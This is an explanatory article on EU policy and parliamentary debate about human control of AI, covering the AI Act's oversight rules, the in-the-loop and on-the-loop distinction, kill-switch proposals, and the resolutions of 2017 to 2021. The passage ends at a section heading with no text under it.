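# Human control of AI systems in European Union policy and parliamentary debate

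## How the EU makes AI rules and what it means by human control

In European Union policy, human control of artificial intelligence is the principle that people must be able to understand an AI system, correct it, stop it or decline to use it. The EU's main law on the subject, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its aim is "trustworthy and human-centric" AI, according to a Commission consultation that the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2025) answered. The EU institutions all accept the principle of human control but disagree about what it requires, which systems it covers, and whether the maker or the user of a system has to ensure it.

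### From proposal to law

Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals and, with few exceptions, is the only body that may do so. The European Parliament, whose 720 members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, made up of national government ministers, then examine each proposal and may amend it. It becomes law only if both adopt the same text. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, they can examine a proposal in up to three rounds, called readings, but more than 85% of laws need only the first or the beginning of the second.

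Inside the Parliament, a proposal goes first to one of the 20 standing committees (European Parliamentary Research Service, *The work of the European Parliament*, 2024). One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's report and later leads the Parliament's negotiators. Other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the file. Once the committee has voted, its report usually becomes the negotiating mandate, unless a tenth of all members or a large enough group demands a vote in plenary, the sitting of the full Parliament. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 187 committee mandates between 2019 and 2024. Members challenged 20 of them and lost every time. In 93 other cases, the plenary set its own mandate by amending the text.

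The negotiations take place in trilogues, which are informal meetings between representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise so far. Del Monte reports 973 of these meetings in the 2019–2024 term. The result goes back to the Council and the plenary for formal approval. Members can still table amendments, but passing one would reopen the talks, so the last vote on a law is in practice a yes or no to a finished deal and shows little about who wanted what.

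The Parliament can also state its view on a subject without waiting for a proposal, by adopting an own-initiative resolution. The Council has no part in these resolutions, and they are not binding. A resolution may ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must explain its answer but may refuse. A regulation such as the AI Act, by contrast, binds companies and authorities without any national law in between. The European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021) include a paragraph stating that regulations are "directly and compulsorily applicable in all the Member States". Because members drafting a resolution don't need any government's agreement, resolutions are likely to demand human control more strongly than the law does.

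### The political groups

Members sit with their political group, not with their country. The table lists the groups roughly from left to right, with seat numbers from *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)* (Müller, 2026).

| Group | Political family | Seats after the 2024 election | Seats in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Radical left | 46 | 45 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens and regional parties | 53 | 53 |
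| Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (here "Socialists") | Centre-left | 136 | 135 |
| Renew Europe | Liberals | 77 | 78 |
| European People's Party (EPP) | Christian democrats, centre-right | 188 | 185 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Conservative, sceptical of the EU | 78 | 84 |
| Patriots for Europe | Radical right | 84 | 86 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right | 25 | 27 |
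| Non-attached members | No group | 33 | 27 |

If every member voted for or against, a majority would be 361 votes. The EPP, the Socialists and Renew have 398 seats. The EPP and the three groups to its right have 382, but without Europe of Sovereign Nations they have 355, which is too few. The EPP can therefore look for a majority on either side. Renew and the groups to its left have 311 seats, so they can hardly build a majority without the EPP.

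Observers disagree about how often the EPP sides with parties to its right. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), from the Swedish institute Sieps, concludes that the centrist majority is holding. The first key vote it lists is the election of the present Commission in November 2024, by 370 votes to 282. But Euronews' *Socialists and liberals suspend coalition talks* (2026) reports that the socialists and liberals broke off talks with the EPP on 25 November 2026 because it had again sided with the far right.

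Votes from before the 2024 election involved a different set of seven parliamentary groups, with Identity and Democracy on the far right. Shortly before the election, that group expelled the party Alternative for Germany after several scandals around the party's lead candidate and at the urging of the French party leader Marine Le Pen, according to the German research institute SWP (2024). Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, wanted to unite Identity and Democracy with the ECR. He failed, and the Polish research centre OSW (2024) notes that several ECR members objected to his pro-Russian policies.

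Two new groups replaced Identity and Democracy. Orbán's party, Fidesz, joined Patriots for Europe. Alternative for Germany founded Europe of Sovereign Nations on 10 July 2024 and supplied 14 of its first 25 members, according to Agence Europe's *Eight political parties led by Germany's AfD create new far-right group* (2024). Neither is simply the old group under a new name, which matters when comparing a vote from 2021 with one from 2026.

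### Roll-call, separate and split votes

Under Rule 194 of the European Parliament's Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2025), members normally vote by show of hands, which leaves no record of how each member voted. In a roll-call vote, the Parliament records and publishes each member's choice. The final vote on every report has had to be a roll call since a 2014 rule change, which passed by 617 votes to 23 according to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's files. Amendments get a roll-call vote only on request. Abstentions appear in the record but do not count towards the result.

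A vote on a whole text hides disagreements about its parts. To bring them out, members can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph or a split vote on the parts of a paragraph. Under Rule 192 (European Parliament, 2025), any political group or a twentieth of the members can request a split vote if the text divides into parts with distinct meanings. They normally have to submit the request by the evening before the vote.

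A split vote on paragraph 34 of the January 2021 resolution on AI and international law revealed a division that a single vote would have hidden. The paragraph dealt partly with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Members voted separately on the words allowing such weapons only as a last resort and under strict human control, with a person able to take over command at any time. Those words passed by 360 votes to 314, while the rest of the paragraph passed by 664 to 8.

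Even so, a split vote shows where members disagree but not why. Someone who voted against those words in 2021 may have thought the condition too strict, or may have wanted a complete ban and refused to call any such weapon lawful. Only the debates and the members' own explanations can show which reason a member had.

### The AI Act in outline

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) calls its approach risk-based, with heavier duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The Act bans some uses outright, such as social scoring. It places the strictest duties short of a ban on high-risk systems, meaning AI in products or uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that judges whether a person is creditworthy. The AI Omnibus, an amending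 regulation of 2026, postponed these duties. Transparency duties apply to certain other systems, so that people know, for instance, that they are talking to a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many systems. The duties fall partly on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and partly on the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The Act uses this term for arrangements that let people monitor, interpret, override and interrupt a system in use.

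### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The vocabulary for human control is older than the Act. In April 2019, a High-Level Expert Group set up by the Commission presented the non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Their first requirement is "human agency and oversight", and they name three ways to achieve it. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines these in a footnote.

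With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision the system makes. For example, software may score a loan application and recommend a refusal, but a loan officer must review the file and decide before anything happens. The Commission added that this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". A bank with forty applications a week could have a person review each one, but a payment company that checks thousands of transactions a second could not.

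With a human on the loop, people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it once it runs. For example, software may grant and refuse loans by itself while a loan officer monitors the results and steps in after seeing that refusals in one district have doubled since Monday.

A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. At the bank, this might be the board, which could let the software handle small consumer loans but not mortgages, allow officers to overrule it, or decide not to use it because it denies credit to too many people.

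The Commission said that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. On that view, a bank that had tested its software thoroughly enough could let it run unsupervised.

The three labels are less precise than they look. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a sharper test for the first two, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the bank pays out only after the officer approves, the officer is in the loop. If the bank pays out unless the officer objects within an hour, the officer is on the loop. The two arrangements may feel almost the same to the officer, but when the officer is ill or distracted, the payment is held in the first and goes through in the second.

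Baum and Laux think the gate is not always safer. An officer who clicks "approve" three hundred times a day without reading is still in the loop but oversees nothing. On their account, Article 14 requires the switch kind of oversight, and the person must also be prepared for the task and able to intervene. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise calls oversight effective only if human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Baum and Laux concede that one person often has to do both jobs. The officer who signs off each loan may be the only one placed to notice that the software has gone wrong, but being part of the process makes it harder to judge it from outside. They would add an independent reviewer higher up who looks at the overall pattern.

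EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects on them are serious. In the *SCHUFA* case, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a bank officer's later signature does not prove that a person decided.

### Four powers

The three modes describe where a person stands in relation to the system, but they don't specify what that person can do. "Control" can mean any of four powers. The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* includes all four, with the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate".

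One is the power to understand the system, which means knowing what it can and cannot do, interpreting its output and noticing when it behaves oddly. For example, a loan officer has this power if she knows that the software learned mostly from people with salaries and is unreliable for freelancers. Without it, the other powers are of little use because she cannot tell when to use them.

The loan officer may also have the power to override a single output. If the software refuses a freelance translator a loan, for example, she can grant it anyway, but the software will refuse the next freelancer in the same way.

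Halting the system deals with that by stopping all further decisions. The Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, meaning that neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it does harm. The bank can do this fairly easily by holding pending applications for a human officer. If the software instead treated every unfinished application as a refusal, the state would not be safe. Halting also does not undo refusals already sent, which someone has to find and reverse one by one.

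The remaining power Article 14 gives the overseer is to decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", so the officer can set the software aside for an applicant whose case it was never built for. The human in command makes the larger decision of whether the bank should have such software at all, and the Article 14 powers do not give the officer a say in it.

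## The common good as the reason for regulating AI

The EU institutions want people to control AI for much the same reason, which is that the technology exists to serve people. In January 2021, the Parliament's resolution on AI and international law asked the EU and its member states to ensure that AI is human-centred. Its press release on the vote, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, explains the term as "intended for the service of humanity and the common good".

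### The wording from 2018 to 2026

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (2018), which advises the Commission, had already written of steering AI towards the common good. It described existing efforts to do so as "a patchwork of disparate initiatives" and called for a shared ethical and legal framework. The High-Level Expert Group built on that work in its 2019 guidelines, which set seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

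Human oversight is part of the first of these requirements, but "societal and environmental well-being" is the closest to the common good. In the European Commission's summary, it covers effects on elections, the environment and future generations. The same summary puts the well-being of the user at the centre of human agency and oversight. The well-being of the user and that of society can conflict, since a video app may suit its user well while spreading false claims about an election to millions of people.

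In 2019 the Commission described AI as a tool for serving people and increasing their well-being, "not an end in itself". The same idea appears in recital 6 of the AI Act (reprinted with an introduction in Smuha 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. They help courts interpret the law but impose no duties. Under recital 7, the rules should also take the 2019 guidelines into account. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls those guidelines the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness.

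The binding text is more commercial. Under the European Commission's *Article 1*, the Act's purpose is to improve how the internal market works and encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while strongly protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The words "common good" do not appear in Article 1 or in the first nine recitals, which refer to "public interests". The AI Omnibus, in the version published by the Council of the European Union (2026), describes the aim in the same terms.

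### The argument step by step

None of these texts sets out the whole argument, but together they support one that runs roughly as follows.

AI harms some people who never chose to use it. Suppose a company buys software to rank job applications, and it wrongly puts one woman last. She had no say in the purchase and may never learn that software was involved. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that citizens also often have to use and pay for public services, whether or not they want AI involved. Their examples include software that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised Dutch neighbourhoods and the profiling of families in Denmark to find vulnerable children early.

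Markets do not put a price on this kind of harm, which economists call an externality. The employer pays for the software and gains from faster hiring, but the rejected applicant is harmed by its mistakes. An employer comparing two products has little reason to pay more for the one that makes fewer of these mistakes, so competition alone will not remove the harm. Public rules therefore have to do so by banning the worst uses and requiring precautions in others.

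Human control keeps a person answerable for decisions made with AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's summary of its 2021 resolution, the Parliament held that people must always have ultimate responsibility for decisions, so that the person responsible can be identified. It also wanted a person to be able to correct, halt or disable the system. A rejected job applicant can demand reasons from a recruiter, and a court can hold the recruiter to account, but they can do little of this with a ranking produced by an AI system.

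The claim about prices fits companies better than governments. The Dutch authorities were not selling anything, and a welfare office that wrongly accuses people does so for political and administrative reasons. The need for rules also does not lead directly to human control. A state could instead require thorough testing, or make the provider pay for all damage regardless of who was supervising, and someone would still be answerable. The case for human control needs a further claim, either the moral one that some decisions need a person who can give reasons and take the blame, or the empirical one that people catch errors that testing misses.

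The Commission also argues for regulation on the grounds of trust. In 2019 it warned that careless use of AI would make citizens reluctant to accept the technology. It called ethical AI "a win-win proposition", because respect for rights matters in itself and also helps European companies compete. Both arguments support regulation as long as people avoid harmful systems. But if employers are happy with software that treats applicants unfairly, and applicants don't know about it, only the harm gives the Commission a reason to step in.

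### A public aim in a product law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties empower it to, and they give it no general power to pursue the common good. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. According to Recital 3, the Act uses this power because some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and differing rules could fragment the market. Article 16 of the same treaty, on data protection, supports only the restrictions on police use of AI for remote biometric identification (such as live face recognition), risk assessments of individuals and the sorting of people by biometric data.

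Smuha calls the AI Act essentially product safety legislation. It treats a high-risk system much like a toy or a medical device, which must meet common requirements before it can be sold across the EU. Human oversight becomes a feature that the provider builds in and documents. This approach works well enough for a stop button, but much less well for deciding whether a town should use software to predict welfare fraud at all, because the software could meet every requirement and the town could still be wrong to use it.

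Common rules also limit how strictly a country can regulate AI by itself. Under recital 1, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI unless the Act explicitly authorises the restriction. A government that wanted stricter human oversight of high-risk systems than Article 14 requires would need such an authorisation. Recital 9 leaves some room for national laws that pursue other legitimate aims, such as labour laws and laws protecting minors.

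Even so, the market basis contributes to the common good. Without it, a job applicant's protection would depend on whether her country had passed an AI law, and software from a country with weak rules might still rank her application.

### Rival readings of recital 1

Members of Parliament disagreed about whose good the Act should serve and who should protect that good. The Commission's draft of recital 1 named health, safety and fundamental rights as public interests, and barred national restrictions much as the final text does.

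An amendment by the Socialist Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2021/0106(COD)*, bases the whole framework on "ethical principles" and adds the environment, democracy and the rule of law to the public interests the law protects. It keeps the ban on national restrictions, but her amendment to recital 14 would have let member states add their own measures on transparency and human oversight.

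Jean-Paul Garraud of Identity and Democracy proposed two versions of a change to the bar on national restrictions of AI, both included in Parltrack's *183 Amendments of Jean-Paul GARRAUD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. One replaces the bar with "a clear possibility" for member states to restrict AI systems that could threaten their integrity and sovereignty. The milder version keeps the bar but exempts stricter national laws on fundamental rights.

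Garraud meant control by the state. His other amendments called for member states to control "the entire chain" of high-risk systems and for AI used to manage water or electricity supplies not to come from outside the EU. He was at least as worried about foreign powers as about faulty machines, and giving an operator a stop button would not have addressed his worry about foreign powers.

Gilles Lebreton, who drafted the 2021 resolution, belonged to the same group. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him describing his report as recommendations for "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health". In its version of the text, the committee also wanted the EU and its member states to keep control over AI rules so that nobody could force outside standards on them, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence* (2021). Members could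 therefore vote for "the common good" without settling whether it meant European rules or national independence.

The adopted recital 1 is closer to the Socialist reading. Both it and Article 1 mention democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, although this doesn't prove that the mentions came from Leitão-Marques's amendments. Recital 1 omits the words "ethical principles", but recital 8 mentions the protection of such principles and refers to a request that the Parliament made in October 2020, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, according to Parltrack. Leitão-Marques and Garraud both wanted to let countries go beyond the EU's level of protection, she on human oversight and he on fundamental rights, but the adopted recital 1 contains neither exception.

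### Vagueness

Almost anyone can appeal to the common good, so a judge cannot tell from the phrase alone which side of a dispute is right. A minister who buys fraud-detection software can say that it protects taxpayers, while a family that the software wrongly flags for fraud can say that everyone suffers when the state treats citizens as suspects.

The 2019 guidelines have a similar problem. The Commission admitted that trade-offs between the seven requirements are "often unavoidable" and asked only that people handle them rationally and account for them. In *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, the think tank cep welcomed the guidelines as a useful first step but asked for concrete examples. The Open Knowledge Foundation considers the principles sound but objects to the single label "trustworthy", which covers both a system's technical performance and the oversight around it, even though a system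 can perform well without close oversight, or the reverse.

But a law's purpose doesn't have to decide cases, because its articles do that. The AI Act's articles list banned and high-risk uses. The Commission gave the example that software which suggests an unsuitable book needs less supervision than software which can misdiagnose a cancer. The guidelines also limit balancing. As Laux and colleagues note, they treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. This answers the objection for uses already on the Act's lists, but "the common good" again gives little guidance when someone proposes adding a new one.

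### Trust and acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues instead criticise how the Commission's proposal used the word "trustworthy". In their view, it equated a trustworthy system with one whose risks are acceptable. Trust is an attitude that people have, and a system is trustworthy if that attitude would be justified. Under the proposal, the developer would usually judge whether a risk is acceptable, despite having an interest in selling the system. The proposal defined no role for the people subject to the system's decisions.

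To find out what does create trust, they searched two research databases for work on AI in the public sector and kept 71 of 541 papers. Only nine of the 33 empirical papers met all their criteria for studying what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI, and no study had participants from the EU. The results were mixed. In one study, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an expert's, but in another, US residents were less willing to take a case to a court with an algorithmic judge. The evidence for keeping a person involved was more consistent. In a Japanese experiment, for example, more people trusted a care plan prepared with AI when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision.

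Laux and colleagues warn that people may trust an AI system more because a human is involved, even if that human has little or no effect on the outcome. This is a problem for the case for human control, because a developer could gain undeserved trust by adding useless oversight. If the Commission measured success by public trust alone, it would count this as progress.

One reply is that "trustworthy" is simply a legal term. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) reads the Act as defining trustworthiness as the management of risks, which is separate from anyone's personal attitude. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* adds that people can rely on the system of governance around the technology. High-risk systems carry the CE mark, which is also found on toys that few parents test before buying, and regulators oversee the certification behind it. These replies clarify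 the legal meaning, but a legal definition can't show that the Commission was right to claim, in its 2020 White Paper on AI, that a lack of trust was holding back uptake, because that claim is about what people actually feel.

Someone still has to judge which risks are acceptable. The Commission wanted to reduce risks as far as possible, which seems to avoid openly weighing costs and benefits. The Parliament was more explicit about that weighing and about who is qualified to do it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) considers the Parliament's approach more likely to promote trust, since people will accept such judgements only from someone with the legitimacy to make them. The final Act protects affected people a little more than the proposal did. They can complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the rules, and public authorities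 must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using many high-risk systems.

### The cost of delay

Rules can also harm people who never chose them. If a hospital receives a tool for detecting tumours a year late because its maker had to document the oversight measures, some patients may die of cancers that the tool would have found. Recital 4 lists healthcare, food safety and climate change among the areas where AI can help. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* also mention the societal benefits of adopting AI. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* warned that because the EU had fallen behind China and the US, undemocratic actors might set future technical standards. Companies add arguments about cost and competitiveness, but the objection that rules can harm the public does not depend on them.

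The Commission would answer that protection speeds up adoption because people use what they trust. *Regulating for trust* (2023) notes that policymakers around the world assume the right regulation can shape trust in AI. The evidence for this assumption is thin, and Laux and colleagues mention a case that suggests the opposite. When the UK required annual reports to its parliament on animal experiments, the openness seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists.

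A better answer is that the Act does not regulate most software. An app that recommends books can launch without waiting for an assessment. The tumour detector can't, so the patients a delay would harm have to be weighed against those a faulty tool would harm. Both groups are part of the common good, so appealing to it does not settle how long the hospital should wait.

### The Council of Europe's convention

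A separate treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is not part of the EU and has many more member states, starts from human rights instead of the market. Ó Fathaigh (2019) reports in *European Commission* that the Council's foreign ministers agreed in May 2019 to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. According to Wahl in *EP Input on AI*, a conference on AI and human rights called for such a framework on 20 January 2021, the day the Parliament adopted its resolution.

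The result was the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. HowTheyVote's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* summarises its aim as addressing risks to human rights throughout the lifecycle of AI systems. The convention places duties on the states that join it, including for their own use of AI, so it covers cases like the Dutch welfare software, where the argument about market prices fits badly. States must provide for oversight, accountability and remedies, but the convention contains nothing as specific as the AI Act's stop button. States also have considerable freedom in how they apply the principles to private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence.

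The EU still relied on its power to regulate the internal market to join the convention. The Council cited Article 114 when it requested the Parliament's consent, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101.

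## The position that a person must always be able to halt an AI system

Years before the AI Act existed, members of the European Parliament wanted a way to switch off intelligent machines. In its most general form, their position is that a person must be able to halt any AI system at any moment, whatever it does and however well it has worked so far. In 2017 the Parliament recommended that robot designers include kill switches. In October 2020 it asked for a law requiring that people be able to halt high-risk technologies, and three months later it demanded the same for AI in civil and military use generally.

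### Kill switches and "human-in-command"

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg and the rapporteur for the 2017 resolution, warned that Europe was standing by while robots took on an increasingly powerful role, according to *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017). The full Parliament adopted the resolution that February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

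Paragraph 3 of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The paragraph does not explain what control means, but the annex contains a "licence" under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow. These were meant to let people turn robots off in emergencies, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*.

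The annex also calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". A robot's program should specify which actions the robot can undo and how, so that the user can return to the last good stage of the work, which a kill switch alone would not make possible.

None of this would have bound manufacturers. The switches belong to a charter whose code of conduct for engineers is voluntary, and members asked the Commission only to take the charter's principles into account when it proposed laws. Members were also thinking mainly of physical machines, since their definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which excludes pure software.

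In paragraph 39 of the same resolution, members warned that hacking or switching off computerised devices inside the human body could endanger the wearer's life. Although an obvious off switch on a delivery robot protects passers-by, one on an implant would let a stranger kill the patient. A general power to halt AI systems therefore has to specify who may use it, which the resolution doesn't do.

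The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, took a wider view in an opinion on AI adopted on 31 May 2017. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller of the workers' group, called for a "human-in-command approach" in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". A position paper by the EESC (2019) repeats that wording.

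Muller argued that, as well as having technical control, people should decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including whether they want AI to provide care or make medical decisions. Those choices affect whether anyone can use a stop button later. If a hospital lets software read all its scans and no longer employs enough radiologists, its managers can still switch the software off, but they will be very reluctant to do so.

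### From all AI to high-risk technologies

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020, a consultation document that preceded the AI Act, treated the ability to halt a system as one of several possible forms of human control over high-risk applications, with the choice depending on the use. A person could monitor a system in operation and be able to intervene in real time and deactivate it, for example with a stop button in a driverless car. Limits could also be built in at the design stage, so that the car stops by itself when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable. The paper also listed human review of a decision, either before or after it takes effect.

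Meanwhile, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee was preparing its own request for a law, with the Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco as rapporteur. The first draft covered all AI. Paragraph 1, reproduced in Statewatch's *European Parliament*, says the development and use of AI should always "allow the retrieval of human control at any time".

Members from the EPP and Renew wanted to restrict this. Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists the amendments of Andrzej Halicki, a Polish EPP member. He inserted "high-risk" before "artificial intelligence" in many passages and added a paragraph to Article 2 of the draft law to exclude all other AI. In one amendment, he explained that the aim was to avoid unnecessary burdens, especially for small and medium-sized companies.

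Stéphane Séjourné, a French Renew member, also wanted a law for high-risk technologies only, so as "not to hamper innovation". He named healthcare, transport, energy and finance as sectors to cover (Parltrack, *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)*). His Spanish colleague Adrián Vázquez Lázara signed many of the same amendments, including the one to paragraph 1 (Parltrack, *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*).

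The two groups agreed on which systems to cover but not on when a person must be able to take back control. The last row of the table gives the outcome, taken from the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which the committee sent to the plenary.

| Version of the paragraph on human control | Systems covered | When people must be able to regain control |
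|---|---|---|
| First draft | All AI | "at any time" |
| Halicki (EPP) | High-risk only | "when needed" |
| Séjourné (Renew) | High-risk only | "at any time" |
| Committee report, October 2020 | High-risk only | "when needed" |

"When needed" is weaker than "at any time" because someone has to decide what counts as a need. Suppose the manager of a power station feels uneasy about the software that balances its load, but can't point to a fault. If she has the power to halt it at any time, she can switch it off and investigate, but if she has the power to halt it when needed, the developer could design a stop that works only after certain alarms have gone off. The committee did keep "at any time" for oversight. Article 7 of its draft law guarantees "full human oversight at any time", but says people regain full control, including by altering or halting the technology, "when needed".

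The groups also defined high risk differently, which matters because the position rests on AI being unpredictable. Halicki wanted the term to cover systems that could cause harm in a way that is "random and impossible to predict in advance". Under his definition, recruitment software that reliably rejected every applicant over fifty might not have counted as high risk, because the harm would be predictable. Séjourné's definition depended on whether people could expect significant risks from the sector and the use. The committee's definition is closer to Séjourné's, since it refers to harm "that can be expected to occur". It covers the recruitment software but leaves out any system that everyone wrongly believes to be harmless.

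The committee was more careful than Delvaux's resolution about what should happen after a halt. Recital 11 in Halicki's amendments has the technology "revert to historical functionalities". In the committee's report, the system must instead be able to return to "a previous state restoring safe functionalities", and Article 8 describes the disabling as temporary. If an update makes a hospital's infection alarm unreliable, for example, the staff should be able to go back to last month's version instead of having no alarm. The word "safe" matters because last month's version may have a security hole that the update closed.

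Recital 10 of the committee's draft law states the position most firmly. However complex a technology is, the people deploying or using it must "at the very least" be able to trigger a fail-safe shutdown, alter or halt its operation, or return it to a safe earlier state when it risks breaking the rules. The recital does not mention high risk, although Halicki had wanted it to. But recital 12 applies the law's specific obligations only to high-risk technologies and leaves all others with a general duty to be human-centric and respect human autonomy and safety.

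The European Parliament adopted the resolution by a large majority on 20 October 2020. Its summary of the resolution, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), lists "temporary deactivation restoring safe functionality" among the principles of the law Parliament wanted.

### The broad wording of January 2021

The committee regretted that the White Paper had left out military uses. In its October report, the committee asked that people be able to deactivate any AI system in defence that exceeded its mission or did something unintended. On 20 January 2021, the Parliament adopted Gilles Lebreton's resolution on AI and international law by a much narrower margin. The resolution made a similar demand for civil AI.

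The demand is in paragraph 3 of the adopted text, P9_TA(2021)0009. AI in both military and civil use must be under human control, so that, in the words of the European Parliament's English summary, "at all times a human has the means to correct, halt or disable it". The paragraph lists the events in which people would need those means:

- unforeseen behaviour by the system;
- accidental intervention, as when a technician loads the wrong map into a delivery robot;
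- cyber-attacks;
- interference by third parties with the technology;
- acquisition of the technology by third parties.

Paragraph 3 is not limited to high-risk systems, although the resolution uses that term elsewhere, for example in a call for independent audits. The omission may not have been deliberate. The paragraph comes under a heading about public international law and military uses of AI, and several of the listed events fit a weapon better than an office program. If an enemy captures a drone, its former owner has good reason to want to disable it remotely. Members may have had such cases in mind and added civil use without working out what it would involve.

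The language versions also differ. The English summary has "meaningful human control", a phrase from the weapons debate for control in which a person understands the system, can intervene and is responsible for the result. The Bulgarian text, the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021), has only "human control", so its paragraph 3 calls for the means to stop a system but not for a person who understands it. For security and defence, paragraph 26 requires an operator who fully grasps the situation, can notice when circumstances change and can break off an attack. The resolution has no equivalent requirement for the operator of, say, a chemical plant.

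Paragraph 3 is broader than the 2020 report because it covers ordinary civil software and restores the phrase "at all times", but it is less developed in that it does not mention a safe earlier state. It allows a person to correct a system instead of halting it, so the operator of an insulin pump that gives the wrong dose would not have to turn it off. However, it does not require the pump's makers to offer both options, so a pump with only an off switch would arguably comply.

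### Why testing beforehand may not be enough

A sceptic could accept that AI is unpredictable and still prefer to spend the money on testing, on the grounds that a system tested thoroughly before release should not need to be stopped afterwards. The resolutions do not address this objection directly, but they contain most of the material for a reply.

Testing shows how a system behaves in the conditions that the testers chose. In recital AI of the 2017 resolution, members described robots that learn from their own experience and interact with their surroundings "in a unique and unforeseeable manner". They used this to argue that the liability rules of the time were inadequate, but such learning also limits what a test can prove. A care robot that has spent a year adapting to one household no longer behaves quite as it did when it passed the test. Members also considered real-life trials,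 particularly in cities and on roads, essential for identifying the risks robots pose. These trials expose people nearby to undiscovered faults, so the testers themselves need a way to stop the robot.

Even a system that never changes can fail after passing every test. Completing 10,000 independent test runs without a failure gives 95% confidence only that the system fails less than about once in 3,300 runs. (The usual rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of runs.) An online service that makes a million decisions a day could still get up to about 300 of them wrong every day. More testing lowers this figure but doesn't bring it to zero, and the calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests. Attackers will try to break that assumption by searching for an input that the testers missed.

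A stop function is valuable because people can use it without knowing what has gone wrong. Someone who sees a delivery robot rolling towards a canal can stop it whether the cause is a software fault, a wrong map or a hacker. Most other precautions deal with a particular cause that a designer has thought of. The White Paper's car stops in fog, but its designers would have to add another rule for snow on the camera. A person with a stop button can also respond to problems the designers didn't foresee.

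This is a good argument for having a power to halt, but it does not show that a person must hold it. A second program could monitor the first and shut it down when anything looked unusual, probably faster than a person could. Like the general case for human control, the case for requiring a person needs either evidence that people catch what the program misses or the moral claim that someone must answer for the decision. The Parliament's demand for ultimate human responsibility in paragraph 8 of the 2021 resolution is a moral reason, and it would hold even if the monitoring program were better at spotting faults.

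The argument also does not make testing unnecessary. Halting a system limits harm that builds up over time, such as a series of wrongly refused benefits, but does little about harm that is complete in a second. Paragraph 26 of Delvaux's resolution, on automated cars, calls a driver's reaction time in an unplanned takeover "of vital importance" and asks the industry for realistic values. If a driver needs several seconds to take over and the car will hit a barrier in one, the driver cannot halt it in time. Protection against failures this fast has to come entirely from design and testing.

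### What "at all times" would demand of a spam filter

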